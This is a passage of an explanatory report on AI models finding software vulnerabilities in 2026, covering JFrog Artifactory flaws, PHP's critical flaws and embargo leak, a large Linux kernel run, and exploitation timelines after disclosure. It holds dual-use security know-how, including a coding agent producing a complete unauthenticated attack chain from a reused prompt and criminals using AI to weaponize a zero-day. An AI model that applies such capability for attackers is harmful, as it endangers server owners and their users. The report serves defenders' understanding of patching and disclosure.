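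The August flaw was more dangerous for customers than the July chain because it worked on its own and didn't depend on an unusual setting. Leaving anonymous access off gave administrators some protection against the July chain but none against the August flaw. The July flaws are stronger evidence of what AI can do, though, because their finder is known and because combining several lesser flaws into a serious attack is arguably harder than noticing one gap that is open on every server.

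#### The 3 million GPU hours

On 5 August, after OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat conference, JFrog published its figure of 3 million GPU hours for the whole incident. JFrog gave no breakdown, and the computing was OpenAI's, so the figure presumably came from OpenAI.

The number of GPU hours matters to the dispute over skill and effort. If models need anything like 3 million GPU hours to find a handful of flaws, only a few very rich organisations can use them this way, and most attackers are no better off than before. JFrog drew nearly the opposite conclusion, calling AI models "extraordinary zero-day discovery engines" and arguing that the speed of repair now matters more than anything else in security. JFrog said OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event.

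That is close to Schneier's position, although JFrog was also defending its own record on repairs. Hotz's side can point to noze's description of the flaws as the ordinary kinds for this type of server. AI is also not known to have played a role in Katz's discovery of the ninth flaw.

### The chain that Codex found in four hours

One case suggests that far less computing can be enough. *Ruby gadgets, an AI-found Artifactory hack, and the AI pipeline* (2026), a research roundup published on 17 August by the security training company PentesterLab, summarised an article from a blog called Edra. The blogger had used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to search Artifactory for flaws, with a prompt that another researcher, Adam Kues, had written for the website software WordPress. The blogger changed the product name in the prompt, and after four hours Codex returned a complete chain of flaws. According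 to the article's title, the chain let an attacker run code on the server without logging in.

No single session with a coding agent could have used as much computing as the July incident. Codex would have needed 750,000 GPUs at once to use 3 million GPU hours in four hours. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because JFrog's figure also covers much else and the Edra author did an important part of the work by choosing the target. Still, it weakens the idea that finding serious flaws in Artifactory takes a laboratory's budget.

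The author seems to have done little of the work. According to PentesterLab, the author picked the product, borrowed the prompt and gave Codex a readable version of Artifactory's code, and the agent did the rest. But PentesterLab's roundup is a second-hand account by someone who clearly enjoyed the story, and it doesn't name the author, the model Codex was running or the cost. It also leaves out how many attempts failed first and how long the author spent checking the result. The agent ran for four hours, but the whole project may have taken much longer.

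#### Whether the flaws were new

JFrog had probably already listed two of the flaws in the chain. The first link in PentesterLab's summary closely resembles CVE-2026-42018, which JFrog published on 12 August. Intruder's *CVE-2026-42018* (2026) gives that flaw a score of 7.5. A later link involves a mistake in how Artifactory checks login tokens, the digital passes that a server issues to users. CVE-2026-42016 is the same kind of mistake, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-42016* (2026) gives it a score of 8.1. Attackers later used these two CVEs together.

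The matches aren't certain, because PentesterLab gives no CVE numbers and JFrog disclosed more than one token-checking flaw that summer. The first match is fairly safe to accept, but the second is riskier.

If both are right, the result is somewhat less impressive. CVE-2026-42016 affects only versions before 7.133.11, and JFrog had reached 7.133.27 on that branch by late July. The chain would then have worked only on out-of-date servers, and JFrog would have known of both flaws before the roundup appeared. Codex may even have drawn on JFrog's description of CVE-2026-42016, which had been public since 27 July, but PentesterLab doesn't say when the author ran the search or whether the agent could look things up online.

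Rediscovering a known flaw without help takes most of the skill needed to find a new one, and an attacker can use either against an unpatched server. PentesterLab wondered how many people were already using AI this way without writing about it, and how many more would try after reading the article. The August flaw became public 11 days after the roundup. Someone could have found it by the same method, but nobody has publicly said so.

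### NetSPI's work with Claude

The security testing company NetSPI also reported CVE-2026-42018. Its researchers found four bugs in Artifactory that together let someone without an account download any file stored on the server. Two of them are CVE-2026-42018, which JFrog rated High, and CVE-2026-69107, which it rated Medium. JFrog published both on 12 August.

NetSPI's researchers used Anthropic's Claude to help map the program, follow how its parts call one another and search for particular functions. NetSPI wrote that this made the research much faster and more convenient, but it presents the bugs as its own discoveries and doesn't attribute any of them to Claude. Claude acted as a research assistant, which is well short of the autonomous discovery that JFrog described in July. Assistance of this kind may be more common, given how many professional vulnerability hunters now work with coding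 agents.

If the Edra chain did begin with CVE-2026-42018, two separate teams using AI from different companies found the same flaw. That would fit Schneier's view that many models have the ability. It would also fit Hotz's view, since a flaw that two teams found within a short time was perhaps not very well hidden.

CVE-2026-42018 also makes JFrog's July reassurance look weaker. The flaw let some versions of Artifactory issue a token for the anonymous user even when the owner had switched anonymous access off. JFrog has not said whether such a token would have been enough for the July chain. If it was, some customers who thought their settings protected them were exposed until they installed a fix.

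### The metadata flaws from Oligo Security

Three days after PentesterLab's roundup, Oligo Security published research on two more Artifactory flaws. They let people with few or no rights tamper with package metadata, which tells a build tool what a package is and where to get it, without changing the package itself. *JFrog Artifactory Flaws Enable Software Supply Chain Attacks* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions no use of AI in the research, but this is weak evidence that there was none, because a short news article could easily leave it out.

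One of the two is CVE-2026-65922, the flaw credited to Katz, which accounts for the difference between the counts of eight and nine. The other is CVE-2026-69106, which JFrog published on 12 August and which has a score of 8.8.

Sources disagree about how severe Katz's flaw is. Mascellino gives it 5.4, which is Medium, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-65922* (2026) gives it 7.1, which is High. The CVSS formula suggests why. The attacker needs an ordinary user account, which sets the first part of the score:

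Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835

The description on INCIBE's page says that the losses of integrity and availability are both low, and that confidentiality is unaffected. A low loss counts as 0.22:

Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.22)] = 2.514

The sum is 5.349, which rounds up to 5.4. Rating the loss of integrity as high instead of low raises the impact to 4.217 and the score to 7.1. So the two scores probably differ only in that rating, and the lower score fits the description better.

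Oligo told JFrog about the flaws on 25 June, nearly a month before OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed their incident, so publicity about it can't have drawn Oligo to Artifactory. Outside researchers were already examining the product, and part of the summer's surge in disclosures would have happened without OpenAI.

### The findings compared

At least 11 of the 43 Artifactory flaws that JFrog listed between 27 July and 28 August, a little over a quarter, have a public link to AI. Nine are credited to OpenAI's researchers or models, and NetSPI found the other two with Claude's help. The true share is probably higher, since finders don't have to mention the tools they used. When Rauch wrote his post, guessing that AI had played a role in finding the August flaw was reasonable but far from safe.

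| Flaws | Date made public (2026) | Finder | AI's role | Is that role documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The eight July flaws | 27 July | OpenAI's models; the CVE records name OpenAI researchers | Found zero-days autonomously; the share of each flaw is unknown | Yes, by JFrog |
| CVE-2026-65618 | 27 July | OpenAI researchers | Unknown | No |
| CVE-2026-42018 and CVE-2026-69107 | 12 August | NetSPI | Claude helped analyse the code | Yes, by NetSPI |
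| The Edra chain, which probably includes CVE-2026-42018 | By 17 August | An unnamed researcher using Codex | Produced the whole chain in four hours | Second-hand, by PentesterLab |
| The metadata flaws, CVE-2026-65922 and CVE-2026-69106 | 27 July and 12 August; research published 20 August | Oligo Security | None reported | No |
| The August flaw, CVE-2026-82329 | 28 August | Not public | Unknown | No |

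## What AI agents have found in other software

Rauch claimed more broadly that AI agents can now find flaws like the one in Artifactory. Readers can test this claim without knowing who found that flaw, because AI companies, security firms and software makers have described many other searches. People did most of the work in the earliest searches and much less in the latest ones.

### From expert's assistant to autonomous search

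In 2025 the security researcher Sean Heelan used OpenAI's o3 model to find a zero-day in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many servers run. Heelan explained in *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* that he gave the model no tools or agent software. But he was already examining the same part of the kernel himself and was testing the model on bugs he had found there, so an expert had chosen the target and knew it had flaws before o3 read any of the code.

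Nicholas Carlini, a research scientist at Anthropic, later used Claude Code to find several Linux kernel flaws that attackers could exploit remotely. One was 23 years old, according to *Claude Code Found a Linux Vulnerability Hidden for 23 Years*. "I have never found one of these in my life before," Carlini told a security conference in 2026, adding that with the models he had "a bunch". The remark promotes his employer's product, but it is also a rare direct comparison of the same expert's results with and without AI.

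Anthropic reported much larger results for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Many of the flaws were 10 or 20 years old, and Anthropic wrote that the model had also produced working attacks by itself, including one that gave full control of a FreeBSD server to someone with no account. The company said non-experts could use the model this way too. It searched OpenBSD a thousand times for less than $20,000 in total and got several dozen findings besides a 27-year-old bug. That bug was the best-known Mythos discovery but far from the most dangerous, because it could crash a machine but not let anyone into it.

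All this comes from the company that makes the model. Fixes by other organisations are better evidence, and there are many. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had found in Firefox in a single release, according to Luta Security, a consultancy that helps companies handle vulnerability reports. By late May, about 50 organisations with access to Mythos had found more than 10,000 flaws rated High or Critical. The larger number is weaker evidence than Mozilla's, which includes only flaws that the software's own maker thought worth fixing.

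Firefox is also a better test than Artifactory of Hotz's view that flaws pile up because few people look for them. The best researchers already concentrate on browsers, so a lack of attention can't easily explain why 271 flaws in Firefox had gone undiscovered.

### Results from other models

GPT-5.5 soon matched Mythos, according to the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models. Schneier pointed out that OpenAI had already made GPT-5.5 generally available, so attackers could get a comparable ability despite Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos.

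OpenAI also restricts some models. GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for security work, is available only to defenders the company has verified. On CyberGym, a test of whether an agent can reproduce known vulnerabilities, it scored 85.6%, against 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5, according to SecurityWeek. The gap is small on this test, but a known vulnerability is an easier target than an unknown one because someone has already established that it exists.

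The same reservation applies to Aisle's reproduction of Anthropic's results with smaller models. Aisle knew from Anthropic's announcement which programs had flaws and roughly what they were. Schneier doesn't mention what Aisle gave its models at the start, which greatly affects what the result shows. Correctly identifying a mistake in one short extract is useful, but it skips most of the search. The Linux kernel has about 40 million lines of code, and almost any extract from it will be harmless. Aisle's work is therefore good evidence that small models can recognise serious flaws, but weak evidence that they could have found them unaided.

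The software around a model also affects its results. According to WWT's *Fifty-five days is a long time in cybersecurity*, Microsoft's MDASH got strong CyberGym results without a new model by having more than 100 specialised agents prepare code, scan it and debate the findings. An attacker with an older model and a well-designed system of this kind might do better than one with the newest model and a simple prompt.

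By August, OpenAI had a stronger model for security work, GPT-5.6-Cyber. OpenAI's researchers used it to find two previously unknown flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs websites' code (Help Net Security, *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often*, 2026). Google fixed the problem and gave it a CVE number. OpenAI said it had also found serious flaws in a popular mobile operating system, a widely used database and an operating system kernel, but it didn't name them, so outsiders can't check. Google's own AI had found a 13-year-old flaw in Chrome, according to Constantin's *In one week, AI proved it can break in and lock down* (2026).

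### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two critical flaws that could let an attacker take over a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that nearly 70% of websites use PHP. Researchers at the security company Wiz ranked the flaws among the most severe "in PHP, and arguably in software history".

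OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, an announcement published the same day, credits the security firm Calif with using the model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two flaws. Calif was working in OpenAI's programme of the same name, which aims to improve the security of open-source software. OpenAI added that PHP's maintainers had led the repair and that Wiz had discovered both flaws independently, but it didn't mention what tools Wiz had used.

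That flaw has a longer history than OpenAI's announcement suggests. The PHP Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of PHP's development, recounts it in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The security company Quarkslab audited PHP in 2024, and a Foundation developer noticed the first signs of the problem while fixing one of the audit's findings. The security team thought an attack might be possible but couldn't find a way to carry one out. It also couldn't agree on a fix, because every option risked breaking other software or causing new problems. The work stalled repeatedly, a delay the Foundation called "a structural failure".

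Calif began its audit on 30 July 2026. On 11 August, one of its researchers reported a way to run code on a server through the same underlying problem. OpenAI independently reported the problem the same day. Wiz reported further ways to attack it on 24 August, and OpenAI reported more on 18 September.

Sabin wrote that the discovery proves AI can find critical flaws that "humans missed for decades". That isn't quite right, since one human had noticed part of the problem two years earlier. The flaw's age is also uncertain; Mowshowitz gives it as 14 years. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* is more accurate. It credits AI-assisted researchers with turning a bug that had stumped human developers into working exploits in two weeks. This is impressive in a different way, since PHP's own experts knew where the weakness was but had failed to show that it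 was dangerous, perhaps partly because they were busy with other work.

How much of those 12 days' work Calif's people did is less clear. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that Calif publicly credited another researcher with first discovering the flaw and building an attack. The Foundation had also scanned PHP with Claude Mythos earlier in the year, but it doesn't credit that scan with finding either flaw. One can't conclude that Mythos was the weaker model without knowing how long the scan ran or who directed it. But using a capable model evidently doesn't guarantee finding the worst flaw in a program.

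#### How the embargo ended early

The people working on the repair agreed to an embargo, which barred them from publishing anything about the flaws until a set time. The Foundation had planned to release the fixes on 22 October, but the flaws' CVE numbers began circulating online at about 15:00 UTC on 20 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* says one source of the leak was a forum user who hadn't known about the embargo. Calif also accidentally published a video of its attack, and copies kept circulating after Calif deleted it. The Foundation brought the release forward to 14:00 UTC on 21 October.

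Chainguard, which distributes secure versions of open-source software, published the fix more than six hours before that deadline. It had received the fix early so it could prepare its customers. The Foundation complained that any attacker could now study the fix while every other PHP user was still waiting for it. PHP's developers published the official versions at 13:40 UTC, according to the EU's cybersecurity agency, as cited in EconoTimes' *PHP’s Emergency Fixes Highlight Reliance on Limited Security Staff* (2026).

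Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, justified the decision by citing reports that attackers were already using the flaws. Barnes (2026) replied in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports don't hold up. The best evidence for Lorenc's side is Amazon's record of an attempted attack on 17 October, four days before the fixes (InfoQ, *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack*, 2026). But the Foundation examined several supposed attack programs that circulated on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. Both observations could be accurate, since the attempt Amazon recorded may have failed.

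Chainguard's experience suggests that an embargo of this kind is now very fragile. Its team found the flaw with a simple request to a model after hearing that trouble was coming in PHP. Lorenc said the first warning arrived on a Friday and his team had its result that night. If a hint that vague is enough, an attacker who hears that a serious flaw exists may need only hours to find it, even if nobody leaks technical details.

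### A single run that found 948 Linux flaws

OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* (4 November 2026) reports the largest published result. It describes an automated system that searches the Linux kernel for flaws, confirms them, assesses whether an attacker could use each one, and writes patches. In one run, the system confirmed and patched 948 flaws for $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. That figure covers use of the model but presumably not the salaries of the people who designed the system.

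All 948 flaws let someone with limited access to a machine gain more. Each is less dangerous on its own than the August flaw in Artifactory, which required no access. But an attacker who gains limited access through another flaw can then use one of these to take control of the machine.

This is a usable cost per flaw, unlike JFrog's 3 million GPU hours for the Hugging Face incident, and a small company or a criminal group could afford dozens of flaws at that price. OpenAI also reported that stronger models found more flaws, so the price will probably keep falling.

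### Criminals with a zero-day

Everyone in the cases above was trying to get the flaws fixed. But on 11 May 2026, Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that criminal hackers had used an AI model to find and exploit a zero-day, and were planning to use it against many targets at once (Nusca, 2026, *Google: Hackers are using AI to weaponize zero-day vulnerabilities*). Google said its counter-investigation may have stopped the operation, and that it didn't believe the hackers had used its Gemini model.

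Nusca doesn't name the model or the flawed software, or explain how Google knew that AI had found the zero-day rather than helped to exploit it. Google sells both AI and security services, so it benefits if customers worry about AI attacks. Still, the report came three and a half months before Rauch's post, so to support his argument he could have cited it as a known case of attackers, not just researchers, using AI to find an unknown flaw.

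| Target | Model | What people did | Published cost | Outside confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel (2025) | o3 | Heelan chose code that he was already examining | None | The flaw has a CVE number |
| OpenBSD (April 2026) | Mythos Preview | Anthropic chose the target and built the search system | Under $20,000 for 1,000 runs | A patch for the 27-year-old bug |
| Firefox (by May 2026) | Mythos Preview | Mozilla handled the results and the fixes | None | Mozilla fixed 271 flaws |
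| Unnamed software (May 2026) | Unnamed, probably not Gemini | Hackers planned a mass attack | None | Google reported it |
| Chrome's V8 (by August 2026) | GPT-5.6-Cyber | OpenAI's researchers directed the work | None | Google issued a fix |
| PHP (August 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol | Calif's researchers ran an audit; the exact division of work is unclear | None | PHP's maintainers, and a separate discovery by Wiz |
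| Linux kernel (November 2026) | OpenAI's security model | OpenAI designed the system, which then ran by itself | $1.2 million | Maintainers are patching the flaws |

### Why searching for flaws suits agents

As Ptacek argued, an agent looking for flaws can usually test its own guesses. If it suspects that a server lets people in without a password, it can set up a copy of the server and try to get in. OpenAI's Linux system relied on this kind of checking, which let it handle hundreds of flaws in one run.

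Agents can also try many times at once, and a single success is enough. Suppose that one attempt has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a certain flaw. A person who spent a week on each attempt would probably give up long before finding it. But if an agent makes a thousand independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.002)^1000 ≈ 0.86

Anthropic reported that its search of OpenBSD cost at most $20 an attempt. At that price, those thousand attempts would cost no more than $20,000. Real attempts aren't fully independent, because a model that overlooks some kind of mistake once will tend to overlook it again, so the true chance would be lower than 86%, though still far above 1 in 500.

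This calculation only helps someone who can tell the successful attempt from the other 999. Automatic testing makes so many attempts worthwhile, because paying a person to read every result would soon cost more than the search.

Many of the published cases, including one of the PHP flaws and the ones in V8, involve mistakes in how a program handles memory. Such mistakes often crash the program, which is easy for an agent to notice. The August flaw in Artifactory was a gap in a login check, which may not cause a crash. But an agent can test for such a gap just as clearly, by checking whether the server gives an administrator's powers to someone who hasn't logged in. So the August flaw seems well within what agents can look for, and the similar July flaw that OpenAI reported in Artifactory also suggests this.

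### False reports and expert direction

An agent that skips the testing produces reports that sound convincing but are wrong. Between 1 July and mid-October 2026, the PHP security team published 15 CVE entries. Over the same period it dealt with over 100 other reports that were wrong, repeated an earlier report or described something the team couldn't reproduce. Some of the duplicates must have described real flaws, but someone still had to read them. The PHP Foundation uses AI to check reports and group similar ones, while a person makes every decision and works on every patch.

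Volunteers maintain much of the software in question, and they had no extra time to handle the growing number of reports. Patch the Planet, a programme OpenAI announced in June, is partly an attempt to reduce their workload. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026), security engineers review the findings before maintainers see them. The security company Trail of Bits cleared the schedules of dozens of its engineers for this. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) reported hundreds of bugs from the first week, along with 64 proposed code changes and 51 filed issues across 19 projects.

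Those numbers reflect the engineers' work as much as the models'. People still had to sort the reports, and Trail of Bits and OpenAI paid for that work. A project without such a partner receives the reports unsorted.

Security experts quoted after the PHP disclosure also stressed human judgement and guidance, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Assisted Research Identified One of Two Critical PHP Flaws* (2026). They are right about the PHP case, where Calif's researchers ran the audit and PHP's developers spent ten weeks on the repair. The point applies less well to the November run on Linux, where people designed the system but didn't guide it from one flaw to the next. Human direction has clearly improved results so far, but it looks less and less necessary.

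Finding a flaw and carrying out a complete attack are also separate skills. OpenAI described GPT-5.6 Sol as better at helping people find and fix vulnerabilities than at "reliably carrying out end-to-end attacks". Wiz said showing how an attacker could exploit the PHP flaws took "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Models are getting better at exploiting flaws too, and OpenAI's November system included exploitation as a stage.

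### The work left for defenders

Every real flaw that an agent finds leads to a patch that someone has to install, and the number of patches is rising quickly. Linux versions 6.9 to 6.19 averaged about 500 vulnerabilities per release. TechSpot reports that the number rose to about 1,000 with version 7.0 and passed 1,500 with version 7.2, and that AI tools caught most of the recent ones. The next release could exceed 2,000. These counts don't measure severity, and many of the flaws are probably minor, but administrators have to work out which ones are serious.

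Other software makers are speeding up their fixes as well. Google now patches Chrome twice a week, and Microsoft expects its monthly batches of fixes to keep growing for some time. Browsers mostly update themselves, but servers often don't, because an update can break something a business depends on.

Organisations were falling behind on fixing flaws even before the latest increase. WWT, a technology services company, quotes figures showing that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's KEV catalogue, down from 38% the year before, and that the median time to a complete fix rose from 32 days to 43.

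Attackers can be much faster. In Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Dream said his team had seen an attacker build a working exploit nine hours after a critical flaw was disclosed. Comparing that with the 43-day figure is somewhat unfair, because it sets one quick attacker against the median for a whole population of defenders, but one quick attacker can do a lot of damage in six weeks. The experts Axios interviewed expected defenders to see the benefits two to three years after attackers start to automate, which suggests how long the dangerous period Schneier had predicted might last.

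The delay may last longer in factories and power plants. John Gallagher of the security company Viakoo told SiliconANGLE that repairs there are "glacial", because operators must negotiate when to shut equipment down and a machine that fails to restart can be very expensive. He also used the phrase "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers" to describe an AI developer that warns of disaster while releasing stronger models.

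The PHP release led to hurried patching across the internet. Hundreds of websites, including some Wikipedia services, went offline on 21 October while their owners waited for the fix or installed it. According to InfoQ, many operators spent the day finding out whether they used PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to tell whether the fix had worked.

PHP's developers patched only version 8.2 and later, so users of older versions had no official fix to install. A scan found 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them (about 15%) showed a version that no longer gets updates. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch. Self-hosted Artifactory customers on old branches had the same problem in August, though on a far smaller scale.

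AI can also shorten the work of fixing flaws. The Internet Archive, which runs older versions of PHP, used Claude to write its own fixes and other models to simulate attacks on them, and was back online within a day. It had skilled staff who could check the results, which a small business with a website somebody set up years ago usually lacks.

OpenAI expects many more cases like this. It wrote that it had already found several other significant vulnerabilities and that similar findings would "increase sharply in the coming months", as quoted by Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*. It proposed a five-stage procedure for flaws that affect many products at once:

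1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and build a fix, and use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. A few organisations that protect many others get early warning.
3. Governments join the response.
4. Maintainers tell a wider group of distributors and operators.
5. After the release, the responders publish guidance and help people install the fix.

Maintainers would decide who is told first. More people learn the secret in the second and fourth stages, and the PHP embargo failed after more people were told. OpenAI recognises this risk and has asked for advice on how to weigh early warning against leaks.

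It also asks whether governments or operators should be able to use a vulnerability to get into and patch systems that they own but have lost control of. It imagines a service that would eventually scan the whole internet continuously and either alert the owners of vulnerable systems or install the patch itself. That would protect people who never update their servers, but whoever ran the service could change software on other people's machines.

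## Attacks on Artifactory after the disclosure

Attackers began breaking into unpatched Artifactory servers through the August flaw about three days after JFrog disclosed it. Rauch had posted the day before, when nobody had publicly reported an attack. His point on AI was about how the flaw was found, and people only later asked whether the attackers were using AI too.

### From the patch to the federal deadline

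Fastly, which delivers and filters traffic for websites, counted attempts across its network to exploit the flaw, starting on the day of the disclosure.

| Date | Attempts counted by Fastly | Other events |
|---|---|---|
| 28 August | None | JFrog discloses the flaw and releases fixes |
| 29–30 August | Single digits | Rauch posts on X (30 August) |
| 31 August | About 75,000 | Attackers break into OpenInfra Europe's server |
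| 1 September | About 171,000 | The security firm watchTowr reports attacks; a working exploit becomes public |
| 2 September | About 406,000 | CISA adds the flaw to its KEV catalogue |
| 5 September | No figure | Deadline for US federal agencies |

Security companies and researchers testing for the flaw made nearly 98% of the attempts on 31 August, so that day's total is less alarming than it looks. Everyone else made about 2,000. By the next day, the testers had mostly stopped and attackers accounted for most of the traffic. The number of internet addresses involved grew from a few to nearly 1,400 within a day.

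The count of 406,000 attempts on 2 September doesn't measure how many servers attackers got into. Most attempts came from machines rented from one hosting provider. These machines tried thousands of targets without first checking whether they ran Artifactory, so the great majority of attempts probably didn't reach an Artifactory server.

watchTowr's evidence is smaller in scale but shows what happened after a successful attack. The company runs decoy servers that record what intruders do. Its threat specialist Yordan Ganchev told The Hacker News (2026) that attackers had been using the flaw since 1 September, from a small number of addresses, and that there was no sign yet of mass scanning. This seems to contradict Fastly's 171,000 attempts on the same day, but the hours explain it. watchTowr reported early on 1 September, and Fastly dates the start of the mass scanning to about 16:40 UTC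 that afternoon.

### Three days or 96 hours

*OpenInfra Europe's JFrog Artifactory instance breached, packages potentially compromised* (Zorz, 2026) dates the first attacks to 31 August, three days after the disclosure. *JFrog Artifactory Auth Bypass Turns Fortune 100 CI/CD Pipelines Into Supply Chain* (Callahan, 2026) reports that watchTowr had seen attacks within 96 hours of the disclosure.

Both are right, because Zorz counts to the first known attacks and Callahan to watchTowr's sighting. JFrog published the CVE record at 18:27 UTC on 28 August, so an attack on 31 August came between 53 and 78 hours later. The 96 hours ended at 18:27 UTC on 1 September. Kovacs (2026) had already covered watchTowr's findings in *Critical JFrog Artifactory Vulnerability Reportedly Exploited in the Wild* at 09:59 UTC that day, about 88 hours after the record appeared.

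Fastly gives a third figure, "roughly 72 hours" from disclosure to internet-wide scanning. That matches its data only if the figure includes scans by security testers, because hostile scanning on that scale began about 94 hours after disclosure.

Rauch posted 40 hours before Kovacs's article appeared, and Musk made his forecast 32 hours before it, so neither could have been responding to public reports of attacks. The attacks soon proved Rauch right about how dangerous the flaw was, but they don't show whether an agent found it.

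### What the attackers gained

The intruders on watchTowr's decoys gave themselves administrator credentials. Some stopped there, apparently because they only wanted to check that the attack worked. Others also listed the server's users, groups, stored credentials and links to other Artifactory servers. Ganchev interpreted this as a way to judge whether the target was worth more effort. In a few cases, intruders created extra accounts so they could return later.

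According to The Hacker News' *Attackers Chain JFrog Artifactory Flaws to Gain Admin Control and Plant Backdoors* (2026), Wiz saw attackers use the August flaw between 1 and 8 September to read servers' configuration. In several cases they also took a secret that Artifactory servers in a group use to authenticate one another. An attacker who copied this secret still has it after the owner installs the fix.

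Ganchev's larger worry was that attackers could alter builds, move from Artifactory into a company's live systems and pass malicious changes on to its customers. Rauch had the same danger in mind. The Hacker News quotes his LinkedIn post: "It's an RCE bomb because Artifactory hosts binaries". The sentence that is cut off in the copy of his X post almost certainly continued the same way. So he was using "RCE" as shorthand for poisoning the software that Artifactory distributes, and was probably not claiming that the flaw by itself runs code on the server.

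### What officials and specialists told users to do

CISA gave federal agencies three days to deal with the August flaw. It had allowed 14 days for another Artifactory flaw, CVE-2026-66384, which it added to the catalogue on 27 August with a deadline of 10 September. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security had also issued a notice by then and told users to install the updates.

As of late November, JFrog's advisory on the flaw did not mention the attacks or suggest that customers check for intruders. It gave 28 August as the date of its last update. An administrator who relied on the advisory alone could have upgraded on 5 September, in time for the federal deadline, and left in place an account that an attacker had created on 31 August.

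watchTowr advised owners to treat any exposed server as compromised, inspect its logs, replace credentials and examine the systems connected to it. Fastly recommended cancelling access tokens issued since 28 August, replacing the secrets that servers share, and looking for unexplained administrators or settings. Bissett said owners should also work out what someone with administrator access could have taken from the server or put into it.

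Yasir Zahid of Secure.com warned in SC Media that installing an update in late August did not guarantee safety. JFrog's release of 25 August still had the flaw. Noelle Murata of the security company Xcape told SC Media that companies should check cryptographic signatures on packages independently of the server that stores them. An attacker who controlled Artifactory could then still replace a package, but other machines would not run it. This suggestion is the most useful in the long run because it would also limit the damage from future flaws.

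Bissett advised owners of servers on branches that JFrog no longer supported to keep those servers off the internet until they could move to a newer branch. Support for branch 7.111 also ended on 23 October, so customers who installed its August fix and stayed on that branch will get no fixes for later flaws.

### The attacks that used two older flaws

On 11 September CISA added two more Artifactory flaws, CVE-2026-42018 and CVE-2026-42016, to the KEV catalogue. Wiz had just reported that attackers were combining them. Wiz had seen the first of these attacks on 15 August, almost two weeks before JFrog disclosed the August flaw. They looked like a second wave because the news of them came after the attacks on the August flaw.

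An attacker needs both flaws to take control of a server, so fixing either one blocks the combined attack. JFrog had released both fixes before the attacks began. It fixed CVE-2026-42018 on the 7.146 branch on 28 April, according to The Hacker News, but on the 7.133 branch only on 12 August, three days before Wiz first saw an attack. Anyone who studied the April release could have worked out what JFrog had changed while many customers on older branches were still waiting for the fix.

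Wiz found that the attackers created new administrator accounts on the servers and installed malicious plugins, which let them run their own code there. In several cases they also installed a custom backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return. Some attackers created an administrator account less than five minutes after first contacting the server. Wiz did not think a single group had carried out all the attacks.

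JFrog had mentioned only administrative privileges, but these attackers used such privileges to run code on the Artifactory server itself through the plugins. The August flaw leads to the same privileges, so Rauch's disputed term, "RCE", was more accurate than JFrog's wording suggested.

Intruder lists a federal deadline of 25 September for CVE-2026-42018. CISA also told agencies to follow its rules on checking for intrusions and to stop using the product if they could not protect it.

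#### How slowly owners installed the fixes

Wiz also measured how many servers remained open to attack, as Smith reported.

| Flaw | Time since JFrog announced it | Servers still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-42016 | Six weeks | 59% |
| CVE-2026-42018 | One month | 62% |
| The August flaw | Two weeks | 49% |

Wiz concluded that "patching velocity has been slow". The August flaw got a faster response than the other two, and fixing half the servers in two weeks is quick for an industry where a complete fix typically takes 43 days. But it was still far too slow, because attackers needed three days.

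The last two figures are hard to reconcile. MITRE's CVE record lists branches older than 7.111 as vulnerable to the August flaw. If that is right, every server vulnerable to CVE-2026-42018 was also vulnerable to the August flaw, and the August flaw's share should have been at least 62%. Wiz may instead have followed JFrog's advisory, which omits those branches, in which case the true share would have been higher than 49%. Or Wiz may have calculated the shares from different groups of servers, or counted servers with JFrog's workaround as safe. Wiz also presumably scans only its customers' servers, and companies that pay for a security service may patch faster than others.

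### The breach at OpenInfra Europe

OpenInfra Europe is one victim that came forward. It is the regional hub of the OpenInfra Foundation, which is part of the non-profit Linux Foundation and supports free software for running data centres. The OpenInfra Foundation's best-known project is OpenStack, which organisations use to build their own clouds.

Zorz reported on 30 September that attackers had used the August flaw to gain administrator powers on OpenInfra Europe's self-hosted Artifactory server. OpenInfra Europe dated the break-in to 31 August but discovered it only on 15 September, "after a legitimate user was denied access". The attackers therefore had about two weeks when they could have altered the software on the server, or misused the credentials and connections to other systems the server managed.

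OpenInfra Europe isolated the server and began an investigation. It told anyone who had downloaded or installed software from the server between 28 August and 15 September to stop using that software, remove it from their build systems and treat it as potentially compromised. The period starts three days before the break-in, presumably as a precaution. At the end of September OpenInfra Europe had not determined the full extent of the damage, so its warning isn't proof that the attackers changed any package.

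Even a careful administrator had little time to act. JFrog published the flaw on a Friday evening, European time, and the attackers got in on the Monday, five days before CISA's deadline. It is fairer to fault OpenInfra Europe for the following two weeks, when the attacks were widely reported and a check for unfamiliar administrator accounts might have exposed the intruders.

Wiz's findings imply that there were other victims, but neither The Hacker News nor Smith names any organisation whose servers Wiz saw attackers take over.

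### Whether the attackers used AI

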